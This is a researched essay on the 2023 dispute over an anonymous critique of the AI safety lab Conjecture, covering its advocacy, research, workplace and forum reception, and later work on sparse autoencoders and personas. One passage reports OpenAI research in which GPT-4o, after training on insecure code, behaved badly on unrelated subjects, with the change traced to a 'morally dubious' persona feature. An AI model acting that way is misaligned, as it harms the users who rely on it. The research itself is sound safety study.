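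On LessWrong, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked what Omega meant by expertise and stature. He thought the phrase "in reality" presented a personal judgement as common knowledge. Omega answered that it ranked Conjecture's expertise below that of alignment researchers at Redwood, ARC, the leading companies and academic groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, mainly because it considered Conjecture's research poor. It said it based its view of Conjecture's stature on conversations with many senior researchers, a handful of whom had reviewed the critique without disputing the point.

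Erik Jenner, a researcher at CHAI, replied that research quality was the wrong test for an expert who advises a government. He argued that such an expert should have thought deeply about the problem, know the range of opinion in the field and understand AI more generally. Judging mostly by Leahy's talks and podcasts, Jenner thought Leahy did decently on these criteria. He could name people who were more expert, but closer to 10 than to 100. He also objected to ranking expertise by employer, since some researchers at CHAI hardly thought about safety at all. He added that it would be wrong to tell officials that the field agreed on views it disputed, but that this did not seem to be Omega's charge. Omega corrected its wording to refer to leaders and researchers at the other organisations, but did not answer the rest of his argument.

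Jenner's definition fits the work of briefing officials better than Omega's, because a gifted experimenter may know little about regulation and someone with few publications may explain the field well. His argument doesn't refute Omega's claim about stature, since a person can be knowledgeable without being respected by colleagues. But whether Conjecture falsely claimed stature depends on what it told officials, and nobody in the exchange reported its words.

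The reports of lost goodwill had the same weakness. One commenter asked whether Omega's sources were parliamentary aides, policy staff at DeepMind or strangers from a chat server, and got no answer. The commenter also pointed to an announcement in which policymakers at least professed concern about alignment. The announcement is poor evidence against Omega, since an official can take AI risk seriously and still be tired of a particular advocate. Another reader noted that the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, which made the charge almost impossible to judge.

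### Alarm and unilateral action

Omega also thought that Conjecture's message to officials and the media might be alarmist and make extinction risk seem less credible. It cited Leahy's habit of calling AGI "god-like" in interviews. But it welcomed greater public awareness of the risks. One commenter thought that Leahy had improved most of the articles he appeared in.

Another commenter asked whether raising the alarm might simply be the right response to an alarming situation. A third replied with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several groups could each take a step that would harm them all, and each judges independently whether to take it. If each of $n$ groups has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking the step beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is

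$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 65%. A group that is alone in wanting to act therefore has a reason to doubt its judgement.

The defender of alarm answered that the EA movement had supplied the worst examples of the curse by supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The defender also thought that alarmism could hardly do net harm, because they expected everyone to die within a few years by default. Someone else thought there was a better than even chance of avoiding that outcome without special action, because current training gives AI systems little reason to seek power without limit. A loss of credibility would matter more on that view.

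The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to Leahy's basic message than to his manner. Two weeks before Omega published its critique, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had joined hundreds of researchers in a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so Conjecture was hardly alone in warning of extinction. It could still have acted alone in claiming to speak for the field, or in damaging a relationship that other groups needed, but judging that requires the evidence that Omega withheld.

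One commenter suggested that extreme demands could help moderates. The chemist Linus Pauling sued the American government over nuclear fallout and picketed the White House, which the commenter argued made mainstream disarmament proposals look reasonable. The commenter compared this to the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the psychologist Robert Cialdini's original experiments, the technique worked when one person made both requests but failed when a different person made the second. The comparison is therefore weak, because Conjecture and the moderates were different people. Pauling's case is closer to Conjecture's, but one campaign is not enough to establish how often radicals help their allies and how often they discredit them.

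### Later evidence from lawmakers

In October 2023 Leahy and Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which attacked people who privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly asked for less because they thought a stop infeasible. They called this lying even when each statement was literally true, because it predictably left listeners with false beliefs. The essay directly rejects adjusting one's story to the listener, which Omega had accused Leahy of doing. It is evidence of the view he professed, but not of what he had previously told investors or officials.

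ControlAI, which Miotti founded after leaving Conjecture and where Leahy now works, has since tried speaking plainly on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez reported that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and that very few were up to date on the subject. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The statement they supported warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.

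This is evidence that advocates can talk about superintelligence and extinction without losing politicians' goodwill. It supports Conjecture's remedy less clearly, because the statement calls for regulation but not explicitly for a ban. The supporters were also a small, self-selected minority of Parliament. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* has a similar limitation. It reports that readers responded much better than expected to a blunt book on the danger that its author wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that most of the elected officials approached declined to comment.

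None of this shows how officials reacted to Conjecture in early 2023. ControlAI's briefings came later, with different speakers and a public that had heard much more about AI. A count of supporters also omits any officials who quietly stopped answering messages, which is the kind of harm Omega described. The closest evidence in time is the British government's list of participants for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which includes Conjecture alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government was evidently still willing to deal with the company, but the invitation doesn't show whether Conjecture's earlier meetings had made officials less willing to listen to anyone else.

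## The dispute over research, evidence and working at Conjecture

Omega's criticism of Conjecture's research relied much less on confidential sources, because Conjecture's posts were public. In *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Omega wrote that the posts did not make their assumptions clear or state how strongly the company believed its hypotheses. It thought the evidence looked cherry-picked and that Conjecture published too readily, which diluted standards in the field. Many posts reported an isolated observation that nobody built on or tested in another setting. Conjecture had published nothing peer-reviewed, and Omega advised it to review work internally and aim for papers good enough for a machine learning conference.

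Omega judged Conjecture's research against Redwood's, and rated two Redwood papers as more novel and more rigorous than anything from Conjecture. One traced how a small version of GPT-2 finds the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The other introduced causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by replacing internal activity that should not matter if the explanation is right, then checking whether the network behaves as before.

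Omega gave little evidence for its judgements. It gave no example of cherry-picked evidence and discussed only three outputs in detail: *Simulators*, the polytope paper and the infohazard policy. JWS, an EA Forum commenter, complained that the technical case amounted to a statement of Omega's own beliefs. Max H, who was considering full-time safety work, thought Conjecture's plan would fail but did not consider its research poor. He had written several posts in response to the research and said he would not have done so if it were poor.

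Better support came from a LessWrong commenter who had known some of the founders at EleutherAI and called Leahy a friend. The commenter was unconvinced by the attack on Leahy's character, but thought that only a few of Conjecture's posts had reached the level expected of the team. They also thought the public research gave little reason to recommend the company. A friend had reason to be generous, so this criticism counts for more than Omega's unsupported claim. Conjecture had also admitted that its output was weak.

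The LessWrong version of the critique rates most of Conjecture's research below the average conference paper. Hobbhahn objected that this comparison was unfair because Conjecture had presented most of these posts as preliminary. On 14 June Omega dropped the comparison, but in the same edit lowered its verdict on the combined research to below workshop standard. Omega labelled this an edit for clarity and did not mark it with the symbol for changes of view in its change log, so a reader relying on the log would not have known that the judgement had changed.

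Omega could say little about cognitive emulation because Conjecture had kept the details secret. Omega called the project incredibly ambitious and doubted that it was tractable. According to Omega, Conjecture had not answered readers who asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan. Omega suggested that the company show the details to a few trusted researchers if it could not safely publish them. Conjecture did not respond to this sensible proposal in its letter.

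### What *Simulators* claimed

Omega got one of its few specific criticisms wrong. It wrote that *Simulators* ends with confident speculation, such as the claim that a model that adopts the persona of a superintelligent AI will simply be superintelligent. A LessWrong commenter replied that the essay doesn't end that way or make that claim anywhere.

The essay supports the commenter. It ends with topics for later posts and an appendix. It also argues that a predictive model can simulate agents of any competence up to the limit of its own power, so a weak model playing a superintelligence remains weak. The essay speculates about extremely powerful models, which may be what Omega had in mind, but Omega left the sentence unchanged in the edited version.

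Omega found the essay's framing helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought most people working on the alignment of language models already had similar ideas. Hobbhahn answered that writing down what a handful of experts know is a real contribution, and he doubted that most of them had thought it through in as much detail as janus. On LessWrong, Mishka called the essay the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022.

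### Output or process

Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had co-written Conjecture's sparse autoencoder post, had joined him there. He therefore had colleagues who knew Conjecture's research first-hand, and in praising the post he was praising their work.

Hobbhahn thought it was a mistake to criticise a hits-based lab for its early output, because such a lab finds little until it finds something big. He argued that such criticism would push researchers towards small, safe projects and turn alignment into "academia 2.0". Shah asked how funders should then decide whom to fund. He argued that they could not be obliged to fund anyone who claimed to be pursuing hits, so a defender of Conjecture needed to give reasons to expect a hit from it.

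Hobbhahn focused on the process that produces the research. He said that if he were deciding whether to give $10 million to a team under Shah, he would consider Shah's past results but would mostly be betting on Shah's ability to find good directions. He agreed that Conjecture's output had not been impressive, but gave the company credit for responding by working in shorter cycles and looking for more hits. Shah accepted that other factors mattered, but thought Hobbhahn should argue for them directly instead of criticising Omega for looking at the research.

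How much a run of failures reveals depends on how rare successes are. Suppose that a good lab has a 10% chance of a hit on each project and a poor lab has a 2% chance. The probabilities of ten misses in a row are

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.98^{10}\approx 0.82.$$

Ten misses would then cut the odds that a lab is a good one by rather more than half. That is too much evidence to ignore, as Hobbhahn's first comment nearly did, but not enough to settle the matter. Omega liked hits-based research but thought that $10 million and a team of twenty were at the high end of what anyone should support on speculation alone. It asked Hobbhahn when he would start to expect results, and he gave no threshold.

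Hobbhahn offered ARC as a counterexample. He said a cynic could claim that its theory group had produced only some nice framings, but he believed in the group because its process made sense. Omega replied that ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had a record of important work before he started it, while nobody at Conjecture had such a record. A LessWrong reader said Omega had overlooked a senior technical expert at Conjecture, Beren Millidge, who was third author on the sparse autoencoder post. The reader then learned that Millidge had just left.

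Omega also argued that ARC's theory group had three people, a tenth of Conjecture's size, and that it would be disappointed in ARC too if the group had been ten times larger and had spent close to $10 million. Hobbhahn understood that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, not all of them all the time, and put the real ratio at two to four times. Omega's ratio is too high even on its own figures, since Conjecture's whole staff of 22 was about seven times the size of the ARC group, or about five times without the third whom Omega assigned to products. Hobbhahn's count is better for comparing research teams, but Omega's is closer to what a funder would want to know, because a funder pays for the whole company.

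They also disagreed about how to count costs. Hobbhahn admitted that Conjecture's work on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, had been less influential than the best papers from Redwood and Anthropic, but said that about three people had done it in two weeks. Omega replied that the calculation should include the cost of a lab's misses as well as its hits. Omega was right, because a hits-based lab asks funders to pay for many failures, and the cost of the one project that worked is weak evidence of whether the lab as a whole was good value.

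### Sparse autoencoders after 2022

Omega assessed three of Conjecture's outputs, but not its most influential technical result, the sparse autoencoder post of December 2022. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built artificial data from known features and found that sparse autoencoders could recover those features. Their results on a real language model were preliminary. Hobbhahn told Omega that the work had led several independent researchers to change direction. Omega said that this improved its opinion, and asked whether those researchers had produced anything worth reading.

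In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which a leading machine learning conference accepted. In October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a similar result on a very small model and cited the Conjecture post. By mid-2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.

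In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent in prompts than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity. The team gave the method lower priority, but researchers still use it widely to explore what a model represents when they do not know in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind released a large new set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models in December 2025, and Anthropic used the method in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

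Neuroscientists had developed sparse coding in the 1990s, other researchers had applied a version of it to language models in 2021, and Anthropic had suggested it as a way to separate overlapping features a few months before Conjecture's post. Conjecture contributed an early, simple demonstration that others could pick up quickly. Hobbhahn was therefore right about its influence, and Omega underestimated how useful a preliminary post could be.

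It is harder to credit Conjecture's research process. The post came from the quick, unpolished style of work that Hobbhahn defended, but one success picked out afterwards does not show how often such work succeeds, and people outside the company produced the evidence that the method worked on real language models. A hits-based lab also has to recognise a hit and pursue it. Conjecture moved to cognitive emulation within months, and most of the people who could have developed the method left. If the company thought that interpretability research was itself dangerous, dropping the work was consistent with its aims, but then the method's later success is not evidence of good judgement either.

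### *Simulators* and later work on personas

*Simulators* has stayed relevant for longer than Omega's assessment would suggest. Its central distinction, between a model and the characters it can produce, is now common in research on how AI assistants acquire their personalities. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit *Simulators* as one of the earlier statements of the idea.

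OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some experimental support to the view that training can change which character a model plays. The researchers trained GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure computer code, and found that it then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, they traced much of the change to a feature associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening that feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

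Omega had asked for such tests, writing that exploratory essays were fine to start with but that writers must eventually submit their conjectures to theory or experiment. Others did the testing, on a narrower claim than the essay's full picture of a simulator. Omega also had a point about novelty. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas published a related account of language models only three months after *Simulators*, and the commenter from EleutherAI dated the core of the theory to mid-2021 at the latest, before Conjecture existed. Conjecture can take credit for employing janus while they wrote the essay, but not for the original idea.

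### Advice against an employer

Hobbhahn had also objected to Omega's advice that people should not work at Conjecture. He thought such advice required an extremely high standard of evidence, especially in public, where many readers would lack context. Someone inexperienced might read the critique and simply not apply. He added that people who believed in cognitive emulation could reasonably join.

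Shah had privately advised people against organisations on less evidence than Omega had gathered. He thought critics should face a lower burden of proof than people who recommend an employer. He saw some reason to favour positive recommendations, which encourage people to start things and keep up morale, but he gave more weight to incentives. Every organisation recommends itself, he argued, while its critics gain nothing and may suffer for speaking. The organisation will also point out mistakes in a negative account, whereas nobody has much reason to correct a flattering one. He said that if someone publicly called Conjecture a great place doing great work, without giving details, nobody would accuse them of using their power irresponsibly.

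Hobbhahn changed his mind and agreed that negative advice should not need more proof than positive advice, and that Omega's advice had been appropriate. He would still have worded it differently, and he thought people giving either kind of advice should say whom it applies to.

Shah's argument is reasonable, but it depends on the organisation being able to answer. Conjecture could have corrected a mistake about its published research more easily than a report from an unnamed source about an unnamed meeting, so critics who rely on such reports need more proof.

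Omega softened its advice, partly in response to Bruce, a commenter who asked what someone should do if they had an offer from Conjecture but none from the places Omega preferred. Omega expected this situation to be rare. It was ambivalent about whether such a person should join Conjecture or do independent research, and it thought the company might suit a few people who were excited by cognitive emulation, could work with little mentorship and could resist pressure to work on capabilities. In the LessWrong version, Omega expected most engineering and research jobs at prominent AI labs to offer better mentorship than Conjecture. In the edited version, it instead recommended academic posts and applied teams at large technology companies for training, because these do less to advance AI capabilities.

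### Testimony about the workplace

The harshest account of working at Conjecture came from a commenter, Ryan Carey, who was not one of Omega's authors. He had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, and none was positive. As he understood it, Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation, and most of the team had left on poor terms. He also wrote that Conjecture had abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had already flown to Britain. Leahy's 99% confidence that AGI would arrive by 2100 and the gloomy forecasts shared by most staff made him worry about overconfidence and wonder about groupthink. Another commenter thought Conjecture's mission would naturally attract people with such views.

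One current employee replied that he enjoyed working at Conjecture and had grown a lot there, and that all six colleagues he had asked enjoyed it too. Someone who had recently left agreed, describing the work as occasionally intense and recommending the company, especially to people in Europe. Several current and former staff told Hobbhahn they expected Conjecture to prepare people better for a career in alignment than an ordinary team at Google, the kind of job Omega favours in the edited version of its critique.

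Both sets of testimony are probably skewed. Unhappy people are more likely to tell their stories to outsiders, and few employees will tell a colleague that they dislike their job. Both accounts can be true, since the change of direction hurt one team much more than the rest. Omega named some of the people who left, so the departures are not in doubt. The claim about the cancelled workshop comes only from Carey, but nobody in the thread denied it, and the current employee said he was not commenting on Carey's other points.

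There was less evidence about how staff took criticism. Max H found Conjecture's researchers not at all defensive in his few exchanges with them. Another EA Forum reader doubted Omega's claim of defensiveness until reading janus's LessWrong reply to the critique.

### Anonymity and balance

TheAthenians, an EA Forum commenter, asked why Omega wrote critiques rather than evaluations. The commenter wrote that a group of anonymous people looking for faults made the EA community feel hostile. Omega replied that it meant to cover strengths as well, and that Conjecture was large enough to rebut the arguments easily if they were specious.

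Omega was less clear about whether it was being one-sided on purpose. It told one commenter, TheAthenians, that its emphasis on faults was justified because organisations already advertise their strengths. Another, Pablo, asked it to give good and bad points the weight it thought they deserved, without correcting for anyone else's bias. Omega then said that it was not trying to balance its critiques in any particular direction, which is hard to reconcile with its answer to TheAthenians. Readers will think worse of Conjecture if they take the critique as Omega's full opinion than if they take it as a corrective to the company's publicity.

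JWS raised a different problem with anonymity, which was that Omega's authors could not use any trust they had earned through their work in AI safety to vouch for claims whose evidence was ambiguous. JWS also thought professional consequences would be at least partly justified for anyone who published damaging claims that turned out to be false. Omega said it shared the frustration, and on 15 June it added a note urging readers to talk to others in the field and draw their own conclusions. The note helps readers who already have contacts in the field, but Omega had said it was writing for newcomers, who mostly have none.

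Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, strongly disagreed with both of Omega's critiques but valued the evidence about Leahy's character. He had been thinking of publishing his own substantial concerns about Conjecture, and he offered to comment on Omega's future drafts. Conjecture staff had regularly worked from his organisation's offices in 2022, so he had probably seen more of the company than most commenters. His concerns lend some independent support to Omega's unease, but he did not say what they were.

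### Reception on the two forums

EA Forum readers rated the critique much higher than LessWrong readers did. Both sites score posts by karma, the sum of readers' votes for and against, with more weight for established users. A few hours after publication on 12 June 2023, Omega reported that the LessWrong version had about 30 karma from 8 votes. By one commenter's later count, approval and disapproval on LessWrong had nearly cancelled out, leaving 13 karma from 66 votes, while the EA Forum version had 113 from 80. A subsequent count gave 24 karma on LessWrong and 154 on the EA Forum.

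One reader suggested that Conjecture was culturally closer than other safety organisations to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. Another added that Conjecture, like many rationalists, expected AGI soon and thought disaster likely, so an attack on the company could feel like an attack on rationalists. A third was doubtful, because Conjecture was in London and Leahy had said that he did not get on with rationalist culture. This reader pointed out that the Redwood critique had 338 karma on the EA Forum and 1 on LessWrong, and wondered whether the two communities viewed criticism differently. These figures are weak evidence for that, because only 12 people had voted on LessWrong, where Omega had posted the critique several weeks late.

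The gap opened before Omega edited the EA Forum version, so the edits cannot explain why it opened, but they may have helped to keep it wide.
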